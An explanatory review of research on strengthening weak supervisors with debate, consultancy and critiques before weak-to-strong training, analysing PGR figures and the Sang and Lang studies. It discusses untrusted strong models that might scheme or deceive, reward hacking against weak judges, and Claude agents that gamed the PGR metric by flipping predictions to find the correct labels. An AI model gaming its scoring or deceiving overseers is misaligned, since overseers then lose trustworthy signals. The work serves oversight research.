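# Using debate and AI critiques to strengthen weak supervisors before weak-to-strong training

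## What does it mean to help a weak supervisor before it trains a stronger model?

In machine learning, a supervisor is the person or model that supplies the labels another model learns from. Supervised training usually assumes that the supervisor knows the task better than the model does. That assumption fails once a model does work that its supervisor cannot fully check, and researchers have two broad responses. *Scalable oversight* gives the supervisor AI help so that it judges better than it could alone. *Weak-to-strong training* trains the stronger model on the supervisor's imperfect labels, in the hope that it will outperform the supervisor. Since 2024, several groups have combined the two. A weak supervisor, which may be a small model or a person, reads a debate or a critique by a stronger model and then labels data to train the stronger model.

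The motive is a worry that people may be unable to supervise stronger models reliably. A standard way to steer language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. Raters could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted or whether it is safe to run. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) repeats the example, and by then models were already writing vast amounts of code. If raters regularly approve of a certain kind of mistake, training teaches the model to make it.

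### The three-step experiment

Nobody can yet run the real experiment, in which people supervise a model far more capable than themselves and then check how it went. Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, proposed an analogy in which a small model stands in for the people. For any task with known answers, the experimenter does the following:

1. Create the weak supervisor. Finetune a small pretrained model (that is, train it further on this one task) with correct labels, then have it label a fresh set of items. The correct labels give the supervisor its limited competence.
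2. Train the strong student. Finetune a large pretrained model on the small model's labels, errors included.
3. Train the strong ceiling. Finetune the same large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could have done.

A student might beat its supervisor because a large pretrained model already has good internal representations of many tasks, so the labels only need to indicate the task, not teach it. But training also pushes the student to reproduce the labels, and with unlimited data a perfect learner would reproduce the mistakes too. Burns and colleagues tested this with models from the GPT-4 family that differed by up to seven orders of magnitude in training compute. On 22 language benchmarks, a GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the distance to the ceiling, and nearly 80% when an extra training term rewarded the student for confidence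 in its own predictions. On the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward model (the model that predicts which answers people prefer), students usually recovered only about 10%.

The measure behind these percentages is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

A student no better than its supervisor has a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0%, and a student that matches the ceiling has a PGR of 100%. *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) reports results on judging whether a proposed answer to a science exam question is correct. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on correct labels scored 90.0%. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller model's labels scored 91.5%, and the same large model trained on correct labels scored 93.4%, which is the ceiling. The student therefore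 gained 1.5 of a possible 3.4 points, a PGR of 44.1%. When the supervisors had debates to read, the student reached 92.6%, a PGR of 76.5%.

That jump reflects a small gain in accuracy. Debate added 1.1 percentage points, and PGR rose by 32 points because the whole gap was so narrow. On a dataset of human preferences in the same study, the gap ran from 48.8% to 50.8%. Both figures are about chance for a balanced two-way choice, so PGR means very little there.

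PGR also depends on the starting score. Lang and colleagues subtract the *unassisted* small model's score even for the debate pipeline, so their figure combines the benefit of better labels with any gain the student adds. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that debate recovered about 45% of a performance gap in mathematics, starting from the score of a strong model trained with an unassisted judge (72.6%). If we start instead from the weak judge's own score on the validation problems (66.7%), the debate-trained model recovered about 76% of the gap and the model trained with the unassisted judge about 56%. Either starting point is reasonable, but the 45% and Lang and colleagues' 76.5% do not measure the same thing.

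A high PGR on one pair of models may also not carry over to other models. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a chat dataset and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude agents reached 0.97 in a further five days. When the team tried one of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it produced a gain of half a point, which was within the noise.

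Burns and colleagues acknowledge that the stand-in has its own limits. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, because they learn from human text, so they may easily imitate human errors. The large models in these experiments were comparatively bad at imitating the errors of small ones. The pretraining data also contains plenty of human-level work on tasks like the test tasks, but there may be no comparable data for superhuman work. Both differences could make the experimental results better than those in the real case.

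### Debate, consultancy and critique

Scalable oversight tries to improve the weak supervisor, while weak-to-strong training uses it as it is. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) defines the aim of scalable oversight as finding training protocols that use advancing AI capabilities to let people give accurate training signals to superhuman AI. These protocols usually exploit some structure in the task. For example, an answer may be easier to check than to produce, or a hard question may break into easier parts.

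In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two instances of a model argue for opposing answers over one or more rounds, and a less capable judge decides which is right. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, which would give the debater with the true answer an advantage. The theory predicts accurate verdicts only once the debaters have been trained to play close to their best. In many experiments, including Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study, researchers prompt existing models to debate without training them for it, so the results are indirect evidence about debate as a training method.

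In consultancy, one model argues for one answer and the judge may question it, but no opponent argues back. Michael and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as a baseline for debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that much ordinary use has the same structure, since a person has to decide whether to accept a single model's answer. Consultancy becomes easy to beat if the experimenter assigns the consultant the wrong answer half of the time, as Kenton and colleagues concede about their own comparison. In *open* consultancy, the model argues for whichever answer it chooses, which makes the comparison fairer and is closer to what would happen in training.

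A critique is a narrower kind of help, in which a model reads an answer and tells the judge what, if anything, is wrong with it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) build a form of debate on critiques in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A proposer gives an answer and defends it, a critic agrees or disagrees, and the judge rules on whether the answer is correct. The critic has no assigned side, so it acts more like a checker than an advocate. They also report that earlier work found model-written critiques help people find flaws in summaries and code, although critics sometimes invent flaws. The same body of work found that larger models are better critics and also write answers that are harder to criticise.

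In self-critique, the same model writes both the answer and the critique. The advantage is that the critic is exactly as capable as the author. The risks are that the two share blind spots, or that the model has no reason to expose its own mistakes. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues address the second risk by training one model in both roles with opposed rewards, so the critic loses whatever share of the judge's votes the answer wins. In their set-up, self-critique and debate are much the same.

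### How the pieces fit together

A combined pipeline starts with a set of items, such as questions that each come with a proposed answer. The experimenter hides the correct answers from the supervisor.

1. The assistant writes. For every item, a strong model produces a debate, a critique or some relevant facts.
2. The supervisor reads the item together with this text and gives an assisted label, either a plain yes or no or a probability that the answer is correct.
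3. The strong student trains on the items and the assisted labels.
4. The experimenter scores the student on held-out items with known answers, and compares it with a student trained on unassisted labels and with the strong ceiling.

In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (Sang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the labelling step produces a dataset with only the question, the proposed answer and the label. The dataset leaves out the arguments, so they affect the student only when they change the supervisor's label.

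The assistant is often the same base model as the student. The usual reason to keep a weak supervisor, even when the strong model is capable enough to help it, is that the strong model can't be trusted. Without supervision, it might state falsehoods as fluently as facts or pursue a goal its developers didn't intend. The supervisor filters the strong model's outputs, and debate or critique is meant to give it information it can use to judge them. Whether a weak supervisor can do this is the central empirical question about these pipelines.

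Scoring requires the correct answers, but it is hard to keep them from influencing the rest of the experiment. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that a real application would have no correct answers. They also admit that they checked students against correct answers many times while developing their methods. As a safeguard, they held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks. Some of Wen and colleagues' agents worked out the correct labels for the items they were least sure of by flipping individual predictions and checking whether the reported PGR rose.

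A weak supervisor can get help during its own training or only when it labels data for the stronger model. Lang and colleagues add a three-turn debate to each of the small model's training examples, so that it learns from correct labels how much weight to give such debates. Sang and colleagues skip that training and use an off-the-shelf chat model with 1.8 billion parameters, which reads background facts or arguments from a 7-billion-parameter model only when it labels. Both studies used the same set of science questions, but debate improved the stronger student model in the first and made it slightly worse in the second.

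In reinforcement learning there may be no fixed set of labels. In Kenton, Janzer and colleagues' experiment, the strong model answers a maths problem, the critic responds, and a frozen weaker judge votes eight times on whether the answer is correct. The share of favourable votes becomes the reward. Training on rewards lets a student find new ways to make the judge err, whereas the worst it can do with fixed labels is copy their errors.

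The basic experiment also makes the generous assumption that the supervisor has learned from correct labels on items as hard as those it will judge. People supervising superhuman work would not have such labels. A closer match is an *easy-trained* supervisor, a weak model that has seen reliable labels only for easy items and must then label hard ones. Burns and colleagues describe a related problem, easy-to-hard generalization, in which the student gets reliable labels for easy examples and none for hard ones. *EnsemW2S* uses a group of easy-trained weak models to supervise stronger models on more complex tasks. Help for an easy-trained supervisor must extend its judgement to items unlike any it has learned from, which takes more than correcting a few labels.

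### The case for combining them

Jan Leike (2023), in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, described ways to combine the two approaches soon after the OpenAI experiments, which he co-authored. He wrote that either approach could in principle be enough if it worked perfectly, but he expected developers to use both. In two of his eight combinations, the human supervisors get help before they produce labels. In one, people use AI assistance to compare model outputs, and the developer then uses weak-to-strong methods to train the most powerful model available as a reward model on those comparisons. In the other, people judge debates, and the strong model learns to extend their judgements to new debates.

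His other options combine the methods differently. One splits tasks into pieces small enough for a weak-to-strong reward model to supervise. Two more apply the methods in sequence, one by using a weak-to-strong model inside an oversight procedure and the other by starting with oversight. Another uses oversight for tasks that people can supervise and generalization for tasks they cannot. In the remaining two, one method trains the model and the other checks the result. Many of these plans end in a reward model that another model will optimise against, so Leike called the robustness of such a reward model an important question that nobody on his team had yet studied.

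Leike was also uneasy about the whole approach. On tasks that nobody can evaluate, weak-to-strong training involves a "leap of faith on generalization", because the developer has evidence only from other tasks and has to trust that it carries over. A superhuman model should be able to tell when its developers are taking that leap, and Leike thought this "a particularly natural point for models to turn on us". He said he was not a fan of taking it, and suggested using weak-to-strong models for validation instead, or to reduce the human data that oversight needs. Helping the supervisor probably makes the leap shorter, since people or small models can then reliably label more of the tasks. But it doesn't remove the leap, because on the hardest tasks the supervisor may be no more able to check the help than to check the answer.

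Ansh Radhakrishnan, writing on the Alignment Forum at about the same time, argued that researchers should stop treating the two approaches as separate fields, because both try to train a model well when its developers have trouble evaluating the labels. He thought researchers should mix the methods freely and compare any new method of one sort with the best of the other. In one hybrid he suggested, a human rater asks the model to critique two responses, then chooses between them and states how confident they are. A reward model trains only on the confident choices, or on all of them with an added term that favours confident predictions. In another hybrid, a person splits a task among copies of a language model, and a stronger model learns to imitate the combined system from labels with noise deliberately added to discourage it from simulating the system's mistakes.

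If a model is not trying to deceive anyone, researchers can compare methods fairly by withholding the correct answers in some domain, tuning each method as well as they can, and seeing which scores highest. Wen and colleagues did roughly this when they tuned several earlier methods on the same data, including one that trained the strong student to write critiques for its weak teacher. Most of the methods reached a PGR of around 0.2. Radhakrishnan was much less sure how to test weak-to-strong methods on a model that schemes against its overseers. A commenter on his post argued that no weak-to-strong method could pass a test in which a red team controls the strong model, while some oversight methods probably could. If that is right, a fair comparison would favour oversight when the model is scheming, which is the case that worries people most.

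The question is hard partly because researchers disagree about what weak-to-strong generalization is. Burns and colleagues presented their set-up as a small-scale analogy for the supervision problem, which researchers could use to compare methods of any kind, including scalable oversight. In an appendix, they also list "weak-to-strong generalization techniques" beside RLHF and scalable oversight as tools for aligning a model. Some critics call this a category mistake, because the hope that a student will generalize well does not specify a procedure. Treating the set-up as an analogy suits assisted supervision better. The three-step experiment is then a testbed, and debate and critique are among the methods to test on it.

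Radhakrishnan's practical objection has influenced the experiments more than this dispute has. A supervisor must be able to follow instructions and understand an argument before the argument can help it, and in 2023 models could barely do so. OpenAI's GPT-2-level supervisors fell far short. Lang and colleagues left out GPT-2 models for this reason, and Sang and colleagues switched from GPT-2 to a chat model for their experiments with help. In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study, the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, gained nothing from reading debates, and it did better without them on questions that had no source text. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) still describes a capability threshold for the judge, although some models that were recently at the frontier are now above it.

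Weak-to-strong research is most informative when the supervisor is much weaker than the student, but help works only on a supervisor that is already fairly competent. Experiments that combine the two therefore tend to use a small gap between supervisor and student, which limits what they can show. Lang and colleagues' student, for example, has twice as many parameters as its supervisor.

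## Do debate transcripts improve a weak model's labels and the student trained on them?

Two teams have run debate through the whole pipeline, from the assistant's arguments to the finished student, with conflicting results. Sang and colleagues found that debate made the labels slightly worse and did not help the student, while Lang and colleagues found that it beat every other method they tried. Both teams used Qwen models, an open-weight family from Alibaba, and tested them on SciQ, the set of science exam questions with proposed answers to judge. Half of those answers are right, so guessing scores 50%.

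### An untrained judge reads debates

Sang and colleagues' weak supervisor was a chat model with 1.8 billion parameters and no training on the task. A 7-billion-parameter base model (one with no training to follow instructions) served as the assistant, and a second copy of it became the student. The debate worked like this:

1. Two instances of the 7B model each write an explanation. One assumes that the proposed answer is correct and the other assumes that it is incorrect.
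2. In the second and third rounds, each instance reads the other's latest explanation and rewrites its own. The prompt tells it to treat the opposing text as additional information. It doesn't ask for a rebuttal.
3. The judge reads the latest explanation from each side and replies Yes or No.
4. The team draws 2,500 Yes labels and 2,500 No labels at random and trains the 7B student on them.

The judge relabelled the data after every round, and a new student was trained on each set of labels, so the experiment also tests whether more debate helps. In a separate run, the assistant supplied background facts instead of arguments.

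| Help for the judge | Label accuracy (%) | Student accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 67.6 | 82.6 |
| Debate, one round | 64.2 | 81.9 |
| Debate, two rounds | 66.2 | 82.2 |
| Debate, three rounds | 66.7 | 82.2 |
| Background facts | 74.9 | 84.8 |

The judge did worse with debates than without them after every round, though the gap shrank each time. The student's losses could be noise, since the largest is 0.7 percentage points and the standard error for a student with 82% accuracy on 2,000 test items is nearly 0.9. The 3.4-point drop in label accuracy after one round is less likely to be noise. Debate clearly didn't help this pipeline, and it may have hurt it slightly.

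One failure case gives some idea of why. The question is what organic chemistry studies, and the proposed answer is hydrogen. The explanation in favour is a rambling claim that hydrogen doesn't always count as organic but is the most abundant element in living organisms. The explanation against gives the textbook definition, that organic chemistry studies compounds containing carbon. The judge answers Yes. When the same judge sees only the question and the proposed answer, it correctly rejects hydrogen, although part of its reasoning is wrong. The two results aren't fully comparable, because the judge has to answer only Yes or No after the debate but writes out an explanation in the other case.

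Sang and colleagues offer two reasons for the poor result. One is that the models weren't capable enough. The base model struggled to follow the debate instructions, and the long, tangled context was too much for such a small judge. The hydrogen case fits this account, as does the improvement over the rounds, which they attribute to the explanations becoming more concise and focused.

They also suggest, much less convincingly, that debate suits subjective questions better than science questions, which have definite answers. If refuting a lie is easier than telling one, that advantage should be greatest on questions with definite answers. Lang and colleagues also got their largest gain in accuracy on the science dataset.

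### Background facts help more than arguments

Sang and colleagues had the same 7B model write a short passage of background facts for each question, which the judge read before deciding. This was a base model, so it needed examples of the format, and the 1.8B judge wrote them. The quality of the examples hardly mattered, since they only had to show what kind of text to produce.

Label accuracy rose by 7.3 points and the student's accuracy by 2.2. The judge improved markedly in four of the five subjects tested, most of all in chemistry. With 11 runs combined, label accuracy reached 76.8% and the student's accuracy 85.1%.

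The student therefore gained about 0.3 points for each point of label accuracy. The debate runs give ratios of 0.2 to 0.4 in the other direction, but the differences behind them are too small to support a firm conclusion. The ratio is low partly because the student already outscored the judge by 15 points when trained on unassisted labels, so it presumably avoided repeating many of the judge's errors even before they were corrected.

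The ratio was lower still when the student learned from examples in its prompt, without finetuning. Sang and colleagues showed the 7B model five labelled examples and asked it to judge new items. Replacing the judge's unassisted labels with facts-assisted ones raised accuracy from 81.9% to 82.1%. When the prompt also stated the judge's confidence in each label, accuracy rose from 83.6% to 84.3%. Five examples can do little more than show the model what the task is, and slightly wrong labels do that nearly as well as correct ones.

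Judging from the prompts, facts may have worked where arguments failed because the assistant wrote them after seeing only the question. It didn't know which answer the judge would be considering, so it had no side to take. For many exam questions, a passage of relevant knowledge will contain the answer, and the judge then only has to check whether the proposed answer matches. In a debate, the judge always gets a case for each side, so the transcript helps only if the judge can tell which case is better.

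But the strong model's background knowledge helps only if the model is honest. If it wrote false claims, no opponent would warn the judge, and the errors would end up in the labels. Debate is meant to protect against this. The experiment shows that a small judge can benefit from a knowledgeable assistant that isn't trying to mislead it. Scalable oversight is motivated by the harder problem of an assistant that might be.

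### A supervisor trained to read debates

Lang and colleagues gave debate much better conditions. Their supervisor was a 7B model that had practised on debates before it labelled anything, and both the assistant and the student were 14B models. They used up to 20,000 items from each of four datasets. Besides SciQ, these were BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), CosmosQA (commonsense questions about a short text) and AnthropicHH (people's preferences between assistant replies). For each dataset, they did the following:

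1. Split the items in half, with one half for training the supervisor and the other for it to label.
2. Have two instances of the 14B model debate every item for three turns. Debater A argues for its side, debater B argues for the opposite side and lists flaws in A's argument, and A replies.
3. Append the transcripts to the training items and finetune the 7B model on them with correct labels. Do this four times with freshly sampled debates, which produces four supervisors.
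4. Have all four supervisors label the other half and average their probabilities.
5. Train the 14B student on the averages.

Lang and colleagues call this combination a *debate ensemble* and acknowledge that it takes a lot of compute. With four three-turn debates per item, the assistant writes up to 240,000 turns per dataset.

The table below gives each student's accuracy, with its PGR in brackets. The two rows with an extra loss term are baselines from Burns and colleagues, and the extra term encourages the student to rely on its own predictions.

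| | SciQ | CosmosQA | BoolQ | AnthropicHH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak supervisor, no debate | 90.0 | 87.5 | 86.0 | 48.8 |
| Student, no debate | 91.5 (44.1) | 88.2 (30.4) | 88.0 (51.3) | 49.5 (35.0) |
| Student, no debate, confidence loss | 91.4 (41.2) | 87.9 (17.4) | 88.2 (56.4) | 49.5 (35.0) |
| Student, no debate, product loss | 91.6 (47.1) | 88.1 (26.1) | 88.1 (53.8) | 49.2 (20.0) |
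| Consultancy | 91.5 (44.1) | 88.3 (34.8) | 87.8 (46.2) | 49.3 (25.0) |
| Market-making | 91.6 (47.1) | 88.2 (30.4) | 87.6 (41.0) | 49.5 (35.0) |
| Debate, one supervisor | 91.7 (50.0) | 88.4 (39.1) | 88.2 (56.4) | 49.5 (35.0) |
| Debate, four supervisors, shared debates | 91.8 (52.9) | 88.4 (39.1) | 88.3 (59.0) | 49.7 (45.0) |
| Debate, four supervisors, separate debates | 92.6 (76.5) | 88.8 (56.5) | 88.7 (69.2) | 50.2 (70.0) |
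| Strong ceiling | 93.4 | 89.8 | 89.9 | 50.8 |

The debate ensemble produces the best student on every dataset, and Lang and colleagues conclude that debate helps a weak model extract trustworthy information from an untrustworthy strong one. Their sample transcript is weaker support for this conclusion. The question is what people use to lift large masses of scrap iron, and the proposed answer, electromagnets, is correct. Debater B objects that electromagnets only hold and manipulate magnetic materials and are too weak to lift them. Debater A replies that electromagnets are not used for holding and that people do use them to lift. Lang and colleagues call this a convincing rebuttal, but A only repeats its claim and adds a false one. If the transcript is typical, a supervisor trained on such debates probably relies on which side sounds more plausible and learns little from the refutations.

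### Consultancy and market-making

The comparison with other kinds of help favours debate largely because of how the experiment was set up. Lang and colleagues assigned the consultant's side at random, which they concede makes consultancy a weak baseline. The consultant also got only one turn, while the debaters had three between them.

*Market-making*, which Evan Hubinger proposed in 2020, uses one model to try to change the judge's mind. In the version here, the unassisted 7B model first picks an answer, and the 14B model then writes a single argument for the other one. On SciQ, the 7B model is right about 90% of the time, so about 90% of these arguments defend a wrong answer. A trained supervisor could learn to believe the opposite of what they argue, but that would only recover the 7B model's original prediction. It isn't surprising that the students did about as well as they would have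 with no help.

Lang and colleagues don't say whether they also averaged four supervisors in the consultancy and market-making runs. If they didn't, those runs should be compared with a single debate-assisted supervisor. Debate's lead over consultancy on SciQ then shrinks from 1.1 points to 0.2, and its largest lead over either method is 0.6 points, over market-making on BoolQ.

### How much of the gain comes from debate?

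A single debate-assisted supervisor produced a student 0.2 points better than an ordinary supervisor's student on SciQ, BoolQ and CosmosQA, and no better on AnthropicHH. These gains are about as large as the differences among the three baselines without debate. Most of the reported improvement appeared only with four supervisors, each given its own debates. On SciQ, going from one supervisor to four accounts for 0.9 of the 1.1 points.

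Lang and colleagues don't report results for an ensemble of supervisors without debates, the control that would show whether the ensemble alone explains the gain. Other work gives some reason to expect an ensemble to help without debates. *EnsemW2S* improved students by combining weak models without debates, and Sang and colleagues got better labels from groups of small models trained on different samples of data.

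However, indirect evidence suggests that plain averaging is probably not the main cause. When the four supervisors shared one set of debates and differed only in their random seed, averaging them added at most 0.1 points on the three informative datasets. Lang and colleagues conclude that the variety of the arguments matters most, which seems right, but the variety might not need to come from debates. Four independently sampled sets of background facts, or four one-sided arguments, would also give the supervisors different samples of what the 14B model knows. Nobody has tried this with trained supervisors.

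The paper also doesn't report how accurate the debate-assisted labels were, so the only measured effect of debate is on the student. This leaves several possible explanations for the gain:

- The averaged labels may simply have been more accurate.
- They may have expressed uncertainty better. If the four supervisors disagree after reading different debates, the average is an intermediate probability, which pushes the student less hard towards a possible mistake.
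- They may have moved closer to what the student already believed, since the student's own base model wrote the debates.

The last possibility deserves more attention than it has had. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025), a later study without debate, let a 14B student keep its own answer whenever a classifier judged that it probably knew the right one. The study also smoothed the remaining weak labels using the labels of similar questions. With a 1.8B supervisor on SciQ, this raised the student from 88.1% to 90.6%. The method requires correct labels from another dataset to train the classifier, but it shows that a student can gain more than two points largely by relying on its own knowledge. Debates written by the same model could be an indirect way of doing this, and a simple check would be to let the 14B model label the data directly.

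### Testing the headline figures

A narrow gap inflates the PGR figures on the other datasets too, as it does on SciQ. Debate raised accuracy by 0.7 points on BoolQ, 0.6 on CosmosQA and 0.7 on AnthropicHH, while PGR rose by 18, 26 and 35 points, respectively. A 0.1-point change in accuracy moves PGR by about 3 points on SciQ and more than 4 on CosmosQA.

AnthropicHH is best left out because even the ceiling accuracy is close to chance. A PGR of 70% on this dataset means only that the student's accuracy rose from slightly below chance to chance. Lang and colleagues dropped it from their later study and kept the other three datasets.

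On SciQ, the gain is probably real but not certain. If the test set has about 2,000 items, as in Sang and colleagues' version, 1.1 points is 22 items and the single supervisor's 0.2 points is four items. Each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points. A comparison of two students on the same test is more precise than this, since they will get many of the same items right, but the results table has no error bars or repeated runs. Lang and colleagues also built on OpenAI's public code. Burns and colleagues promised results like their own from that code only "when using large model size gaps and multiple seeds", and the debate experiment has a small gap.

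The consistency across datasets offers only limited reassurance. With AnthropicHH removed, debate did better on all three remaining datasets, which would happen one time in eight if it had no effect. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, got a similarly inconclusive result on more datasets when it repeated the basic weak-to-strong experiment with open models. A loss term that rewards confidence beat ordinary training on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average gain was small and uneven, and a standard significance test gave a p-value of 0.135. EleutherAI concluded that the evidence for the method was weak.

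PGR also exaggerates the difference between the two debate studies. Sang and colleagues report no ceiling for their 7B student, but Lang and colleagues' 7B model scored 90.0% on SciQ after training on correct labels. That score can serve as a substitute, though only a rough one because the two teams used different amounts of data. On that basis, Sang and colleagues' student had a PGR of about 67% with unassisted labels and 77% with background facts, so a 2.2-point gain in accuracy raised PGR by 10 points. In Lang and colleagues' study, a gain half that size raised PGR by 32 points.

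### More supervisors and more turns

Lang and colleagues varied the ensemble from three to six supervisors. Accuracy jumped between three and four, then levelled off. Averaging usually brings steadily diminishing returns, so the abrupt jump is odd and may be partly luck. They ran this test only on SciQ and AnthropicHH, so half of the evidence comes from the dataset on which nothing can be learned.

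Lang and colleagues tested longer debates on the same two datasets. Accuracy fell steadily as the debates grew from three turns to six, which they attribute to the 14B debaters losing track of long transcripts and of their instructions. They didn't try one or two turns, so the experiment can't show whether the replies add anything to the opening arguments.

Sang and colleagues saw the opposite trend, with labels improving over three rounds, although their judge read only the final explanations and never a growing transcript. In a 2026 mathematics experiment, Kenton and colleagues also found that additional turns helped when the judge was weak. They handicapped the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words, then compared an answer alone, an answer with a critic's response, and an answer with a response and a rejoinder. The handicapped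 judge's verdicts held up best during training with all three turns and worst with the answer alone, and the trained model's accuracy followed the same order. With the normal judge, the rejoinder brought no advantage.

These results are consistent if further turns help a judge that can't solve the problem alone, until the models can no longer follow the argument. The 14B debaters in the Lang study apparently reached that point after three turns. Kenton and colleagues used much more capable models, but still describe their result as only tentative evidence for longer debates.

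### Why the two studies disagree

The results disagree much less when both studies use a single supervisor. Debate changed Sang and colleagues' student by −0.4 points after three rounds and Lang and colleagues' SciQ student by +0.2, and neither change is distinguishable from zero. This comparison doesn't explain why debate made the untrained judge's labels worse, or why four sets of debates worked so much better than one.

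The labels most likely got worse because the supervisor had not been trained to use transcripts. A supervisor trained on transcripts with correct labels can learn which arguments to trust and which transcripts to ignore. Consultancy tests this, because an argument for a randomly chosen side carries little information and is wrong half the time. With trained supervisors, consultancy changed the students' results by no more than 0.2 points on any of the four datasets, apparently because the supervisors had learned to discount the arguments. The 1.8B chat model had no such training, and in the hydrogen case it abandoned a correct verdict after reading a poor argument.

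Training also matters more than size for the labels themselves. In their later study, Lang and colleagues finetuned a 1.8B Qwen model on SciQ, and it scored 83.8% without any help, while Sang and colleagues' chat model of the same size, which was not finetuned on the task, scored 67.6%. This 16-point gap is more than twice the gain from background facts, and more than twice the 6-point gap between the finetuned 1.8B and 7B models. The figures come from different data splits and slightly different models, but the gap is too wide for these differences to explain much of it. However, people who supervise superhuman models would have no labels like SciQ's to practise on.

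Size probably also plays some part. Elasky and colleagues found a capability threshold above which debate beat consultancy, and the pairs that cleared it were far stronger than anything in these two studies. In one pair, Claude Opus 4.6 debated with Opus 4.5 as the judge. In the smallest, a 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model debated with a 35-billion-parameter one as the judge. It would therefore be surprising if an untrained 1.8B judge had benefited.

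The two debates also differed in form. Lang and colleagues told their debaters to attack each other's arguments and gave the supervisor the full exchange. Sang and colleagues told theirs to take the other side's explanation into account, which could lead an advocate to concede points or blur its case. Their judge answered only Yes or No, while the trained supervisors gave probabilities, which could be averaged. No experiment has varied these choices one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown.

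### Attempts to repeat or extend the result

No direct replication of Lang and colleagues' experiment seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Despite its title, *Explanation, Debate, Align* (Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama, 2024) provides no evidence for or against debate, because none of its reported experiments isolates debate. It defines a "debate function", in which a judge scores the strong model's explanation of its answer against the weak model's. This score is added to the quantity that training minimises, which as written would reward the strong model for worse explanations. The experiments test three other techniques, all of which Burns and colleagues had already used. The main result is that a confidence term raises median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%, the same figures Burns and colleagues had reported the year before.

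The closest later test, Adhikari and Lapata's *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025), uses a different setting. Pairs of 7B vision-language models debated questions about images before a judge that could read text but not see the image. The judge received each model's description of the image and two rounds of argument. The models debated only when they disagreed, and each defended the answer it had given. This avoids making a model argue for an answer it would otherwise reject, and saves computation when the models agree.

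On the disputed questions, the judge's verdicts were more accurate than each model's own answers. The weakest model, a version of Molmo, was right on 30.7% of its disputed questions, while the judge reached 46.5% with consultancy and 59.3% with debate. For the strongest, Qwen2.5-VL, the figures were 55.0%, 59.9% and 60.5%. Debate's advantage over consultancy therefore fell from about 13 points for the weakest model to less than one for the strongest. This is discouraging for a method meant to supervise models more capable than the judge, although four models are too few to establish a trend.

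Adhikari and Lapata then finetuned vision-language models on the judge's verdicts and reasoning, and report improvements on held-out datasets. Debate verdicts therefore improved a student without any ground-truth labels. But the judge was weak only in that it couldn't see images. It was a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, more than four times the size of the debaters, and may well have reasoned better than they did. The student also learned from the judge's explanations, which contain far more information than a yes-or-no label. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from learning from a stronger reasoner.

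A more informative repeat would keep Lang and colleagues' method but use models with a wider gap, such as the finetuned 1.8B supervisor and the same 14B student from their later study. The gap between those two is 9.6 points on SciQ, instead of 3.4, and about 11 points on BoolQ and CosmosQA. With gaps this large, a one-point gain would move PGR by only about 10 points, and a debate method would have to add several points of accuracy to recover three-quarters of the gap. The supervisor would also be the same size as the judge that debate failed to help in Sang and colleagues' experiment, so the result would show whether training alone is enough to make debates useful to a model of that size.

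## When does a critique help a weak judge label correctly?

Lang and colleagues measured how debate affected the trained student but did not measure how accurate the assisted labels were. Elasky and colleagues measured only whether a weak judge labels a stronger model's answers more accurately after reading a critique, and did not train a student.

### A critic that is free to agree

Each round of the experiment has four steps:

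1. A strong model, the proposer, solves the problem and gives its answer.
2. A second instance of the same model, the critic, reads the answer, decides whether it agrees and explains why.
3. The proposer and critic exchange two rounds of speeches.
4. A weaker model from the same family, the judge, reads everything and rules the answer correct or incorrect.

The problems came from two benchmarks with reliable answers. CodeContests+ supplied 976 competitive programming problems, where a program counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. ARC-AGI-2 supplied 120 puzzles, where the solver must infer a rule from worked examples and apply it to a new grid. The judge sees the whole problem, so the critic has no private information and can help only by reasoning better than the judge.

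The main baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends the same answer without a critic. Elasky and colleagues also ran a shortened version of each format. The judge sees only the answer in the shortened consultancy, and also sees the critic's opening statement in the shortened version with a critic.

| Assistant and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1, debate against consultancy (points) | Wrong answers accepted, consultancy → debate (% of all items) |
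| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 16.0 → 8.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 18.3 → 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 27.7 → 18.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 13.5 → 13.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 13.3 → 14.9 |

The three large gains are statistically significant, but the last two changes are not. A simpler judge prompt cut the gain for the larger Qwen pair to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider more reliable.

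### What macro-F1 measures

Most of the proposers' answers were correct, so a judge could look accurate by approving nearly everything. Macro-F1 penalises this. The Opus results make a convenient example. The proposer solved 72 of 119 puzzles, and the published error rates convert to these counts:

| | Correct answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
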